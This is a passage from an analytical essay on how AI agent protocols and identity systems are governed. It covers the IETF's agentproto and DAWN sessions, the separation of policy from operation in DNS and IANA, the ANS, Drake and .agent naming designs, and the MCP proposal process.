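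Near the end of the two-hour session, the chairs asked for a show of hands on eight questions. The counts come from the IETF's draft minutes, *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026).

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
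| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a group form, with a charter based on this draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Will you help write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Will you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Participants rejected the scope by more than three to one, then asked by three to one for a group with a charter based on the same draft. If roughly the same 210 people answered both questions, at least 68 of them wanted the group but not its scope, which is a coherent position. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the presenters, pointed out that people may have taken "correct" to mean "complete" in the question about scope.

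The count of 124 illustrates why Resnick wants reasons. Some speakers thought the scope was too wide. Brian Trammell wanted the smallest set of building blocks that would support what is new about agents, which is how quickly they connect and disconnect. Stephen Farrell would have dropped the framework, and doubted that anyone knew how to pass authorization safely along a chain of agents. Others thought the scope left out too much. Altanai Bisht wanted the protocol to help applications detect misuse such as fake calls, and Naveed Ihsanullah asked how an auditor could find out who had been responsible for an agent after its session had ended and its credentials had expired. Trammell and Bisht presumably both had reason to answer no, but cutting the scope would satisfy Trammell and disappoint Bisht.

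Other objections concerned MCP. Maxwell Gerber noted in the chat that MCP's next version would remove sessions, so it was unclear how a new session layer would work with it. That version came out five days later. Rosenberg said a new protocol was needed, citing MCP's trouble keeping sessions while spreading work over many machines. That is a fair technical argument, but it doesn't explain why anyone would switch. Santosh Pallagatti asked what would motivate communities already running MCP and A2A at scale to rebuild on something from the IETF.

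Ted Hardie, a long-standing participant, made the proposal that seemed to help most, which was to stop talking about sessions and design a way to carry context (the history and state of a task) between parties that may not trust each other. Rosenberg and some of the critics liked this, although Trammell warned that AI researchers use "context" to mean something else. If the group had simply voted on the scope, it would have rejected it and missed Hardie's amendment.

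The last row of the table is the most worrying for the proposal's chances. More than three times as many people offered to write or review documents as offered to implement them. A gap is normal, because many IETF participants write specifications that colleagues elsewhere implement, but the IETF has always depended on people building what it specifies.

The area director promised a new mailing list, and the chairs invited changes to the charter. Dapeng Liu of Alibaba reported that someone from MCP had already proposed a change. It is uncertain whether the IESG had chartered agentproto by the November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. DAWN's charter, last updated on 22 October, mentions agentproto among the working groups DAWN should coordinate with. That suggests the IESG expected the group to exist, but it doesn't show that the IESG had approved it.

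### What happened to agent discovery

DAWN moved faster, and the changes to its text show what the deliberation achieved. The name first stood for "Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities", and the plan would have let almost any piece of software look for almost any other. Adrian Farrel, who edited the request and co-chaired the session, argued in an email of 20 May 2026 that it would be a shame to miss a general solution by concentrating on agents, and that a general solution would probably not be much more work.

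Few people in Vienna agreed. According to the IETF's notes (2026), Rosenberg called discovery across the whole internet unsolvable and wanted to limit the work to a single organization or domain. Eric Rescorla also thought it implausible, and asked whether anyone who already ran a discovery system wanted to interoperate with the others. This was a reasonable question, since many such systems existed. In the same month, *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng et al., 2026) compared efforts at the IETF, the AAIF, the mobile-network standards body 3GPP and several open-source projects to look for gaps and conflicts. At the end of the session, Éric Vyncke, the area director, said he was unsure whether a charter would follow, though he was more positive than before.

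The IESG did approve one, and IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) has a much narrower scope. It covers clients looking for agents on a local network, inside an organization, or among parties that already trust each other, and excludes open-ended search, ranking, and indexing across the internet. The group will specify the discovery mechanism and the minimum public information about an agent, such as its type, how to reach it, and which protocols it uses.

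Rachid Bouziane wanted the group to define trust before discovery, and Muhammad Usama Sardar argued that leaving trust out made little sense because some of the agents people discover will be malicious. The charter still excludes most trust management, but it requires the group to protect discovery information against tampering and refers questions of identity and authorization to two existing groups. In Resnick's terms, the IESG accommodated Rosenberg's objection but only addressed Sardar's. Sardar could reasonably remain unhappy, because a client can receive an untampered record that leads to a malicious agent. Island's fake listings, for example, would pass this kind of integrity check.

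| Step for DAWN | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|
| First request for a session | 7 May |
| Approved request | 12 June |
| Session in Vienna | 21 July |
| Public comments on the draft charter close | 31 August |
| Approved charter | by 22 October |

The process took 168 days from the request for a meeting to permission to start work, which is quick for an open body. Vyncke had told the session that a charter could be ready for November if the discussion converged by September, and otherwise might not be ready by March. IETF meetings act as unofficial deadlines, and a proposal that misses one is commonly delayed by about four months.

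### How long publication takes

Most of the time needed to reach a decision comes after the charter. In *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (2021), Stephen McQuistin and colleagues used 2.4 million emails and more than 8,000 RFCs to study this process. The median time from first draft to publication rose from about 15 months in 2001 to more than three years in 2020. Protocols became more complex over the same period, which probably explains part of the increase, because a new specification now has to fit with many earlier ones. The median covers only published drafts, so it excludes the effort people put into drafts that expired.

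A typical IETF document takes three years to go from first draft to RFC, which is longer than MCP has existed. At its average pace, MCP would publish about eight versions in that time.

DAWN's supporters hope to finish faster. The draft charter that the IETF put out for comment in August scheduled the protocol to reach the IESG in December 2027, about 19 months after the first request for a session. The second last call, the ballot and the editing would still follow. Groups also tend to miss their milestones, as the group revising the IANA guidelines did.

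Developers can implement a draft long before it is published as an RFC, however, and the IETF encourages them to. QUIC, the transport protocol that now carries much of the web's traffic, is an example. Google was running its own version by 2013 and brought it to the IETF in 2015. A working group formed in 2016 and published the standard in May 2021. Browsers and servers used successive drafts for years before that, so users didn't have to wait for the final text. But the software needed frequent updates, which are much easier to tolerate in a browser that updates itself than on a small company's server.

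### Who takes part in practice

Anyone can read the drafts, join the lists and speak at a session, remotely if necessary, but participation is uneven. Prashant Khare and colleagues mapped the IETF's social network in *The Web We Weave* (2022) and found that the top 10% of contributors sent almost half of the emails. Some concentration is normal in volunteer work, where a few people have the time and experience. It still means that newcomers have to get a hearing among people the chairs have known for years.

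In *Loud Men Talking Loudly* (2023), Corinne Cath, an anthropologist who did fieldwork at the IETF, shows how a culture that prizes blunt argument and relies on informal networks discourages women, people from civil society and others outside the usual circle. Membership rules would not reveal these barriers. Bluntness may well help find technical mistakes, as participants often argue, but rough consensus depends on people voicing their objections, and a chair can't address an objection that someone was too intimidated to raise.

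The agentproto session is a small test of how much well-funded participants control the result. All eight presenters worked for large companies, three of them for Huawei, two for Cisco, and one each for Nokia, Alibaba and China Mobile. None worked for Anthropic or Google, where MCP and A2A began. Companies that sell or run networks have an obvious interest in a new layer of network protocol, and they had the staff to write the drafts and the charter. But they couldn't get the attendees to agree to their proposed scope. Their funding seems to have let them set the agenda but not control the decision, although a proposal that nobody funds may never be discussed at all.

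A developer who runs one MCP server would have had to follow two mailing lists and several revisions of each charter, and attend meetings on different days, just to influence what the groups would later discuss. The length of a process is therefore a barrier to participation, because most people can't wait three years unless their employers pay them to attend.

### AI in the deliberation

Orie Steele, co-chair of the agentproto session, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to produce the draft minutes from two volunteers' notes, the chat transcript and the slides. The draft marks speakers' names as provisional and includes a request for corrections from participants. The chairs remain responsible for the final version.

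A chair who has to answer every issue needs a complete list of them. Many of the sharpest objections appeared only in the chat, where someone taking notes at the microphone could easily have missed them. These included Gerber's point about MCP and Mark Nottingham's question about why endpoints couldn't manage context themselves.

The same dependence makes mistakes more serious. If a summary drops an objection, or merges two that only sound alike, the chair may believe the group has dealt with something it hasn't. Anthropic also created MCP, whose relationship to the proposed work was one of the disputed points. Nothing in the minutes suggests that the model favored its maker's protocol, and anyone can check them against the recording. A community that used this practice for all its meetings would still do well to keep human note-takers, as the chairs did here, and to let the people who raised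 objections confirm the wording.

AI-written contributions can also slow the process. Rough consensus is fairly resistant to a flood of identical messages, since a thousand copies of one objection still count as one. But a participant with a language model can produce dozens of different, plausible technical concerns in an afternoon, and the editors have to read each one to find out whether it is new. The rule that protects a lone critic with a valid objection therefore also gives anyone an easy way to delay a decision. Chairs could ask contributors to explain an objection in person or to show the failure in running code, but either request would also burden some honest critics, particularly those who write in a second language.

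### The case for slowness

The clearest advantage of slow deliberation, beyond letting more people speak, is that it gives a community time to learn whether its first idea was right. If the IETF had chartered a session protocol soon after the Montreal meeting, its engineers would have spent the first half of 2026 designing sessions while MCP, the most widely used agent protocol, was removing them. The engineers might have been right and MCP's developers wrong, as Rosenberg thinks, but the IETF would have settled the design before seeing why MCP's developers had given up on theirs.

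Several speakers in Vienna made versions of this argument. Farrell suggested that the agentproto group wait until others had a working proof of concept and then decide which gaps to fill. Eliot Lear wanted DAWN to allow several solutions at first, compare them in use, and then choose what to standardize. QUIC's history gives some support to this view. While QUIC was in the IETF, its working group replaced Google's own encryption design with TLS 1.3, the common standard for the web, which many more cryptographers had examined.

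Waiting has this value only if somebody is experimenting in the meantime. MCP's quick releases gave the IETF something to learn from, and if every protocol had gone through three years of deliberation, there would have been less evidence to use. The benefit also shrinks as people build on whatever is available. Grace Rachmany asked in Vienna how quickly the IETF could change course if it picked the wrong framework. No answer is recorded, and the question applies equally to a company that ships the wrong framework without consulting anyone.

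The IETF's publication times include both useful months, when critics test a design, and wasted months, when a finished document waits for a volunteer to read it. The increase since 2001 is therefore not evidence that the IETF now deliberates more carefully.

### Shortening deliberation without closing it

DAWN's supporters got a charter three months after the session, largely by giving up internet-wide search, the part on which agreement was least likely. This suggests that narrowing the scope of a decision saves more time than rushing it. However, how to handle internet-wide search remains unresolved, and companies will decide that for themselves in the meantime.

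Deadlines can also help. Suresh Krishnan of Cisco, an agentproto supporter, asked the chairs for a fixed comment period so that the discussion would not fade before the next meeting. A closing date for comments doesn't oblige anyone to decide, so the rules also have to specify what happens if the date passes without an answer. For instance, if a registry has hidden a suspicious server and asked the slow tier whether the case falls within its mandate, the entry might return automatically after 30 days without an answer. The choice of default matters because whichever side it favors gains from stalling.

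An open process that takes three years to publish a document cannot answer a question within 30 days by its ordinary route, so a smaller group has to answer on its behalf. The IETF allows working groups to form design teams, in which a handful of people draft a solution to one problem and bring it back to the group. The team has no authority of its own, and the whole group can reject or rewrite its proposal. Most of the drafting then happens outside the large meeting, but everyone can still object. A design team saves more time if it includes the likely objectors, because otherwise the same dispute starts again when the proposal returns.

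A citizens' assembly is a more radical option. Its organizers choose members by lot, usually adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population, then give them evidence, a specific question, and time to discuss it. Aviv Ovadya and colleagues have proposed a scale, Democracy Levels, that measures how much authority an organization that governs AI gives such a process. Near the bottom, the assembly only advises and the organization may ignore it. Further up, the assembly's decisions bind the organization within a defined remit, and near the top the process also helps determine which questions it takes up.

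A panel with a limited remit could be quick, since its members would need to give it weeks of attention rather than years. It would also hear from people who never join mailing lists. The OX Security dispute would have been a plausible case for a panel, because server and application developers could have weighed the burden that each option put on the other group. A panel would have been a poor way to find the security hole or judge whether a patch worked.

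The IETF already uses a lottery to pick volunteers for the committee that appoints its leaders. Using a randomly chosen panel to decide technical policy would be harder to defend, because IETF participants expect to win by argument, and the panel could override an objection that nobody had answered. A panel would fit better if it had to publish its reasons and its decision expired unless the open process confirmed it within a year. Someone would still have to write the panel's question, and the wording could affect the decision. For example, the panel could be asked "should we break every local server?" or "should we leave a known security hole open?"

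## Separating policy from daily operation in naming systems

For decades, the domain name system has separated the work of agreeing on rules, which can take years, from the daily work of applying them. Several designs for naming AI agents now copy this separation.

A computer that wants to reach example.org first asks a root server which servers handle .org, and then asks one of those servers where to look for example.org. The root servers all answer from the same file, the root zone, which has about 1,400 entries, one for each top-level domain such as .org, .uk or .ai. A wrong entry can make every name under that domain unreachable, so it matters a great deal who may edit the file.

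### One change to the root zone

Businesses, registries, governments and users negotiate policy for generic domains such as .com through ICANN, while the IETF writes the technical standards. IANA, which keeps the IETF's lists of protocol values, also processes changes to the root zone. Each top-level domain has a registry, which keeps the master database of names under it, and registrars sell those names to the public. When a bakery buys a .org name, its registrar sends the order to the .org registry without involving IANA.

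IANA gets involved when a registry changes its entry in the root zone, for example when the registry for a small country replaces one of its name servers, the machines that answer queries about its domain.

| Step | Who acts | Room for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the request | The country's registry | None for IANA |
| Test that the new server answers correctly | IANA's software | Very little |
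| Confirm that the registry wants the change | The registry's listed contacts | None for IANA |
| Check for legal problems, such as sanctions, and for a hidden change of control | IANA's staff | Some |
| Edit and digitally sign the root zone | Verisign, under contract to ICANN | Very little |
| Publish the new copy | The twelve organizations that run root servers | Very little |

The staff review is normally a formality for a new server, but it is much harder when somebody asks to change who runs a country's domain. A ministry may want to take over from a university that has run the domain since the early 1990s, and the university may object. IANA's staff have to consider whether the new manager is competent and whether local internet users support the move, and ICANN's board reviews the case before any transfer. This can take many months.

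IANA avoids the even harder question of what counts as a country. Jon Postel, who ran IANA in its early years, wrote in 1994 that country domains would follow a list of two-letter codes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), because ISO already had a procedure for deciding what belonged on it. IANA therefore first checks a request for a new country domain against ISO's list.

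A narrow mandate also gives the operator a reason to refuse political requests. In late February 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke .ru and other Russian domains. ICANN refused, saying its job was to keep the system working, not to punish anyone. If it had removed one country's domains on request, it would have had to judge later requests as well.

### Replacing the US government in 2016

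Until October 2016, an agency of the US Department of Commerce also had to check that ICANN had followed its procedures before Verisign could publish a change. The agency had greater power through its contract with ICANN for the IANA work, which it could award to another organization. In March 2012 it cancelled a tender for the contract because no bid met its requirements, and ICANN won the contract a few months later with a new proposal.

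In March 2014 the agency announced that it would give up its role if the internet's communities could agree on a replacement, and ruled out one run by governments. The communities took two years to write a plan, and the contract lapsed on 1 October 2016.

Under the plan, ICANN moved the IANA work into a separate non-profit affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), which does the work under contract. PTI is not independent, since ICANN is its only member and appoints most of its board. But a separate company with its own contract and budget is easier to audit than an internal department, and its work is easier to transfer to another operator.

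The contract sets service levels, which are time limits for individual steps. Some limits, such as the one for acknowledging a request, are in seconds, and others are in days. PTI publishes its results, and a Customer Standing Committee of mostly registry representatives checks them every month. The committee can demand a plan to fix a persistent failure and escalate the matter if PTI doesn't carry out the plan. It has no say over individual requests or policy. A wider review team examines the whole arrangement at least every five years.

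Moving the work to another operator is the last resort. A special review would have to recommend the move, and a working group would have to design it. Then the councils for country domains and generic domains would each have to approve it by a supermajority, ICANN's board would have to agree, and the wider community could still reject the decision. Nobody has tried this. It is probably too slow to help in a crisis, and its main use is to remind ICANN and PTI that the customers could leave.

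The IETF can leave ICANN much more easily than the registries can. Its agreement with ICANN lets it move its lists of protocol values elsewhere on six months' notice, and it can do this on its own because nobody else's records depend on where it keeps those lists. The registries have to move together, since two competing root zones could give different answers for the same name.

PTI has met all or nearly all of its service levels in most months since the transition, according to the customer committee's monthly reports. This is good evidence that PTI handles routine changes reliably, but weaker evidence for the new structure, because before 2016 ICANN was already handling most routine changes well. The service levels also measure how long PTI takes, so PTI could meet them all in a month with an unfair decision about a disputed country domain.

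### The Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) builds on domain names instead of replacing them. Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June that it intended to host the project. GoDaddy's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026) reports that ANS formally joined the foundation on 10 November with eleven supporting organizations.

*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), a draft from April, describes a system for registering AI agents under domain names. A company that wants to register an agent at an address such as support.example.com applies to a registration authority. The authority checks that the company controls the domain, issues a certificate for that version of the agent, and records the registration in a public log that nobody can alter without leaving evidence. Any change to the agent's software, even a one-line fix, requires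 a new version number and a new registration, although a software kit automates most of the work.

A five-person steering committee sets policy for the Agent Name Service (ANS). Three of its members come from GoDaddy, a large domain registrar, according to It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*. The first election must take place within 12 months, and after it no company may hold half the seats or more. GoDaddy has also built an ANS registry and sells the domain names that every ANS agent needs, so for now policy and operation are only weakly separated.

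In principle, any organization can run a registration authority or a log, and several can coexist. The Linux Foundation describes ANS as free of "centralized control". Courtney and colleagues are more cautious and call the registration authority and the log the design's two "chokepoints". They also acknowledge that one company may run both for the same agent and could then forge records unless copies of the log's fingerprint are published outside its control.

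Independent monitors compare an agent's live records with the expected values in the log. A monitor that finds a mismatch publishes signed evidence, but it can't order any action. The registration authority can't act on one monitor's report alone. Once enough monitors agree, it checks the evidence itself and can then suppress the agent, so that search services drop it from their listings. Existing customers can presumably still reach a suppressed agent. Suppression can be reversed, unlike revoking the agent's certificate, and works much like hiding a suspicious server's entry in the MCP registry.

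Courtney and colleagues require a revocation to appear within five minutes in the lists that other software checks, but the five minutes start only once the authority has decided. Monitors have up to 24 hours to notice a changed domain record, and the draft sets no deadline for the quorum or for the authority's own check. It also doesn't specify how many monitors make a quorum. A contested case could therefore realistically take anywhere from minutes to days, and most of the uncertainty comes from the steps that involve judgment.

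The monitors also miss a malicious agent if its live records match the log. With its own domain, the postmark-mcp impostor could have registered every version in ANS, including the poisoned one, and the monitors would have found no mismatch. Investigators would still have known exactly which version was malicious and when it appeared.

Courtney and colleagues open with an example in which a payment agent must decide whether to wire $50,000 to a supplier's agent, and an attacker has set up a convincing copy of the supplier's agent on a look-alike domain. The minimum ANS registration would not show which agent is the supplier's, because the attacker does control the look-alike domain. A registered legal identity would help, but it is optional, so the payment agent's owner would have to require it.

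Even how long an old version stays valid is a policy choice. Under the April draft, old and new versions can run side by side for as long as the owner likes. GoDaddy's *Building trust at internet scale* describes a registry, based on an earlier draft, that immediately revokes the old certificate when the version changes. Immediate revocation is tidier and limits the use of outdated software, but it can suddenly break a customer's system.

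Courtney and colleagues left name allocation, fees, disputes and control of the top-level certificates to a future governance paper. The project has since expanded the specification to seven documents, but GoDaddy's announcement lists only technical subjects. A registration authority that wanted to refuse a customer, or a customer who wanted to appeal, would need the rules left to the governance paper.

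Enforcement powers in the domain name system also affect ANS agents. If a registrar suspends a domain, the agent at that address becomes unreachable, and under the April draft, the authority revokes the registration after a lasting failure to prove control of the domain. Since April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars and registries to act promptly on well-documented phishing and malware. The fastest way to stop a malicious ANS agent may therefore often be to complain to its domain registrar, which isn't part of ANS.

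### An identity that nobody can revoke

Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, copies the domain name system's structure more literally. A governance authority would play the role of ICANN, a single registry operator that of Verisign, and competing registrars that of domain registrars. But Drake rejects one of the system's main features, that names are leased and can expire or be taken away, and wants an agent's identifier to be permanent.

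At the strongest levels, each identity needs its own physical security chip or token with a certificate from the manufacturer, so someone who wants a thousand identities has to obtain a thousand devices. This only works if one database lists every device already in use. Otherwise, the same chip could get a new identity from each registry. An April 2026 version of the draft had several registry operators with separate sets of names. Drake had reduced them to one by October for this reason.

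A single operator could become a bottleneck or abuse its position, so Drake requires it to serve every accredited registrar equally and to deposit copies of its data with a third party. The governance authority could then appoint a successor, which would restore the same identifiers from those copies. This resembles the power to replace PTI, but the technical plan for the handover is clearer and there is much less experience of how the people involved would behave.

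Nobody in this system can suspend an individual agent's identity. In April Drake described the registry as "a birth certificate office, not a police department". The governance authority can withdraw a registrar's accreditation, but that affects every agent the registrar serves, and those agents can move to another registrar without the old one's consent. Any service that deals with an agent can still refuse it immediately. Drake also suggests that login credentials last about five minutes, so a registrar's credentials would soon stop working after it lost its accreditation.

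An operator that cannot delete an identity is a poor target for political pressure of the kind ICANN faced over .ru, and a competitor can't use a false complaint to get an agent removed. But every service then has to find out about a malicious agent and block it separately. This would probably be too slow for an agent that steals email unless the services shared a blocklist, and whoever ran the blocklist would then hold the power that Drake withheld from the registry.

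Some mistakes would also be permanent. The database never releases a reservation, so if a registrar wrongly ties a chip to someone else's identity, the real owner can't use that chip to enroll later. A dishonest registrar could also invent devices, and Drake concedes that the central database could not detect this by itself. Accreditation and audits are supposed to prevent both problems, so the trustworthiness of this largely automatic system depends on how carefully the governance authority chooses registrars.

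That authority does not exist yet. A companion draft covers its membership, funding, accreditation criteria and disputes. Until the authority exists, an interim operator is supposed to publish its software, store copies of its data, admit registrars by objective criteria, and promise to hand over the role. For now, Drake's company runs the first registrar, a trial registry and a trial governance site, and Drake runs the two services listed as accepting the identities. The trial registry can create and check identities but doesn't yet support the other commands, including the transfers agents would need if their registrar lost its accreditation.

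### The community bid for .agent

The third design would use ICANN's existing system. In April 2026 ICANN opened applications for new top-level domains for the first time since 2012, and the Agent Community Foundation planned to apply for .agent. The foundation would become the registry, subject to ICANN's contract and policies, and its members would write the rules for who may hold a .agent name. According to Agent Community, members would gain a voice by verifying their identity, not by buying names, and a two-person project would have the same standing as a large laboratory.

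The organization openly acknowledges the objection that it too is a company seeking control of a chokepoint. It says the important question is "whether anyone can take the keys away". This is a good test, and roughly the one the 2016 transition tried to meet for the root zone. The bid promises binding policies and public records, but its public description doesn't explain who would remove a bad registry or by what vote.

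ICANN gives community applicants priority if an independent panel awards them at least 12 of 16 points. The panel can award up to 6 points for how well established the community is, 4 for the fit between the community and the name, 4 for endorsements, and 2 for registration policies. An applicant could therefore get no points for its policies and still qualify with 14. The scoring rewards an established community much more than good rules, so the foundation would have to supply the rules itself.

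If no applicant for .agent qualifies for priority and several want the name, ICANN will auction it. The application fee is $227,000, and the application window closed on 12 August 2026. In *Know your .agent!*, Dyson (2026) expected decisions on community applications in 2027 and named the software company Vercel and the blockchain company Unstoppable Domains as possible bidders. A company that won the auction would set the prices and registration rules for .agent, within ICANN's policies.

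A registry can technically suspend a name within minutes by removing it from its database. The bid does not yet commit to a deadline or specify who would decide on a suspension. It does propose that a name should mean the agent has a verified operator. Partners would do much of the verifying, and owners of ordinary domains could meet the same standard, so the main idea could still be used if the bid fails.

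### Dyson's reservations about ICANN

Esther Dyson chaired ICANN from 1998 to 2000 and now advises the .agent bid, as the essay discloses at the start. People have asked her whether ICANN could be a model for governing AI, and the answer is mostly no.

Dyson's main reason is that ICANN regulates very little. It leaves each registry to decide who may hold a name. Anyone can buy a .org address, even though the domain was meant for non-profits, and technology companies everywhere buy names under .ai, which belongs to Anguilla. Light regulation may be fine for names, which are inert text, but agents negotiate and take actions, and nobody can jail them or frighten them with a lawsuit. The people or organizations behind an agent therefore have to be held accountable, which requires someone to check who they are.

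This is right about what ICANN does, but it is less clearly a criticism of separating policy from operation. IANA processes root zone changes reliably partly because nobody asks it to judge what domain owners do. If ICANN had tried to police every website, it would have needed many more staff and faced constant pressure from governments. Dyson accepts this to a degree, proposing to leave ICANN's role alone and put the stricter rules in one registry. People who dislike those rules could register their agents elsewhere.

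Dyson also complains about participation. ICANN created an advisory body to represent ordinary users, and Dyson, who worked with it after stepping down as chair, found that few of them took much interest because domain names weren't important enough in their daily lives. Agents that spend people's money might attract more attention, but ANS certificates and registrar accreditation probably won't. Developers and companies that sell identity services are much more likely to take part, as they did in the IETF's sessions in Vienna.

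The Internet Society, a non-profit that controls the .org registry, tried to sell it to a private-equity firm, and ICANN's board blocked the sale in April 2020 by withholding its consent. The essay also mentions this dispute but wrongly describes ICANN as the seller. The episode shows that a policy body can keep a useful veto over who operates a registry. But the board acted only after months of protest and a letter from California's attorney general, so the episode isn't evidence that ICANN protects the public interest without outside pressure.

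Dyson wants anyone who registers a .agent name to carry liability insurance, to make accountability practical. An insurer would lose money by covering careless operators, so it has a better reason to check them than a company paid to sell names. The idea is attractive, but insurers have little claims history to price from, and a premium that is trivial for a bank could exclude two-person projects, which are meant to get equal treatment under the bid. Insurers also review customers only once a year or after a claim, so someone else would have to respond the same day an agent started stealing.

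### Which parts of agent identity are mechanical

Root zone changes are mechanical largely because others have already made the difficult decisions. ISO decides which territories get a code, and the registry's contacts confirm that they want a change. The agent designs also depend on outside decisions. ANS relies on the domain name system to establish who controls a name, Drake relies on chip manufacturers to certify that a device is real, and Dyson would rely on insurers to decide whether an operator is a reasonable risk.

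Automated checks work well for registration. Software can check control of a domain or possession of a key in seconds, and it needs to, because the volumes are far larger than IANA's. Courtney and colleagues want a registration authority to handle 1,000 registrations an hour, which is too many for anyone to review by hand. At that rate, it would process as many entries in an hour and a half as the root zone contains.

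An agent registry would find it much harder to rely on an outside list for suspensions than ICANN does for country codes. ISO's list of country codes changes rarely and ICANN can wait for updates, but no outside body currently publishes an accepted, up-to-date list of agents that have turned malicious. A registry that suspended agents for bad behavior would have to define bad behavior, investigate complaints and hear appeals. Most of that is policy work, and PTI's service levels offer little guidance on how to do it.

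A registry can make some suspensions nearly automatic if its slow tier names the evidence in advance, such as loss of control of a domain, a stolen key, or a live record that differs from the logged one. But if an agent sends copies of its user's email to an outside server, somebody has to look at the code to find out whether it is stealing the messages or running a backup that the customer paid for.

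## How authority is divided in the Model Context Protocol and its foundation

One small group of engineers controls both policy and daily operation in MCP, whereas naming systems divide these between different organizations. The project made decisions informally until July 2025, when *Model Context Protocol Governance* (Soria Parra, 2025) set out a hierarchy that largely described how people were already making decisions. Since December 2025 the AAIF has handled money and membership around the project, but it has no authority over the protocol's design.

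### Who holds which role

| Role | How someone gets it | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Takes part in any way | Report problems, join discussions |
| Member | Two to three months of activity, sponsors, no objection within seven days | Submit changes to the specification's files |
| Maintainer | Six months as a member, approval by core maintainers | Run one area, such as a development kit |
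| Core maintainer (six people) | Nomination by a majority of core maintainers and approval by the leads, or direct appointment by the leads | Vote on proposals, overrule maintainers |
| Lead maintainer (two people) | Appointment by the remaining lead | Veto any decision, appoint and remove core maintainers |

Most daily work is handled near the bottom of this ladder. A maintainer of the Python development kit can merge a fix without asking anyone. Model Context Protocol's *Contributor Ladder* tells lead maintainers to step in only on contested governance questions or when the core maintainers can't reach a decision. This is guidance on when to use their veto, which still applies to everything.

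Lead maintainers hold the role for life, and nobody can work their way up to it. The role has changed hands once. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's inventors, stepped down, and in April 2026 the remaining lead, David Soria Parra of Anthropic, announced that Den Delimarsky, a colleague there, would take up the role (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The succession rules let the remaining lead choose the successor. In *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures*, Soria Parra (2025) had considered an open election but rejected it as slow and disruptive at a critical time. That concern is fair if both leads disappear at once, but weaker when one remains, because the rules keep that person in charge until a successor arrives, so an election would leave no gap.

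Two of the six core maintainers, Paul Carleton and Peter Alexander, also work for Anthropic. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) mentions Carleton's employer, and Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* introduced Alexander. The leads vote alongside the core maintainers, so Anthropic's employees have four of the eight votes. A proposal needs five votes, so neither Anthropic's employees nor the other four voters can pass one without support from the other group.

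### The route of a proposal

Contributors must submit a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP) to add or remove a protocol feature, make a change that would break existing software, change the project's processes, or propose anything controversial. Corrections and clarifications can go through ordinary review. This is a sorting rule like those the IETF has for its registries, and it sorts changes mostly by their consequences.

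Suppose a developer wants every MCP server to declare how long it keeps users' data. The proposal will get a formal review only if a working group or the core maintainers sponsor it. According to Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, the core maintainers generally sponsor only their own ideas, so the developer first has to persuade a working group, the volunteers responsible for one part of the protocol. The developer also has to build a prototype that reviewers can run.

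*MCP Group Governance and Charter Template* (Soria Parra and Novotny, 2025) describes how a working group makes decisions. The group's leaders announce a proposal with a deadline of at least five days, or ten if the matter is significant, and treat silence as consent. Any established member can block the proposal with a written objection, but must offer an alternative or explain what would resolve the problem. If the block stands, the group votes, with half of its active members as a quorum, and a simple majority settles routine matters. The IETF's chairs, by contrast, are supposed to keep working on an objection until somebody answers it, however few people share it.

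The group's leaders can also close the proposal if it doesn't fit the project's roadmap. They must give reasons, and the developer may appeal to the core maintainers. A proposal without a sponsor after 180 days becomes "dormant", and the maintainers close it until it finds one. Only the sponsor can then move the proposal from one stage to the next, and the developer has to ask for each change of status.

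The core maintainers used to vote on proposals at their fortnightly meetings. They still meet that often, but the guidelines in force since late November 2026 confine proposal reviews to a window that opens six months before a release and closes two and a half months before it. The agenda comes out two weeks before a meeting, the developer and the sponsor may present the proposal, and a recorded vote then runs for seven days. Acceptance requires votes from more than half of all core maintainers, so for acceptance, not voting has the same effect as voting no. If more than half vote against, the proposal fails, though the developer can revise it and try again. If neither side has a majority, the proposal goes back for more work.

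Either lead maintainer can veto a proposal that wins the vote. The leads are supposed to explain themselves in public, but the Model Context Protocol's governance document names nobody who could overrule them.

If a working group can't settle a dispute, the core maintainers choose one of themselves to resolve it, and the group should hear back within five business days. The maintainer chosen should preferably not share an employer with either side. This precaution against conflicts of interest doesn't apply to the final vote on a proposal, in which every core maintainer may take part. A core maintainer from a cloud company could therefore be unsuitable to mediate a dispute about the data-retention proposal but still vote on it.

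The core maintainers also influence which proposals reach them. The November roadmap from Model Context Protocol (2026) lists five priority areas, including agent identity and the way servers return results. Proposals outside these areas face "a longer queue and a higher bar". Our developer would benefit from presenting data retention as a security feature.

### Four proposals timed

Some proposals move through this system much faster than others. The dates below come from the proposals and the project's index. For the last three proposals, the end date is 21 May 2026, when the maintainers locked the text of the July release.

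| Proposal | Created | Accepted or locked | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep proposals as files with a version history | 20 November 2025 | 28 November 2025 | 8 |
| Mark three features for removal | 14 April 2026 | 21 May 2026 | 37 |
| Replace sessions with explicit identifiers | 11 March 2026 | 21 May 2026 | 71 |
| Make the protocol stateless | 18 June 2025 | 21 May 2026 | 337 |

*PR-Based SEP Workflow* (Cooper and Soria Parra, 2025), the eight-day proposal, changed how everyone else submits proposals. Soria Parra was both an author and the sponsor. The core maintainers approved it 8–0 in a Discord poll. The speed was probably harmless here, since few people would object to better record-keeping. The current rules would prevent a decision that fast because they require two weeks' notice and a seven-day vote, or three weeks in total.

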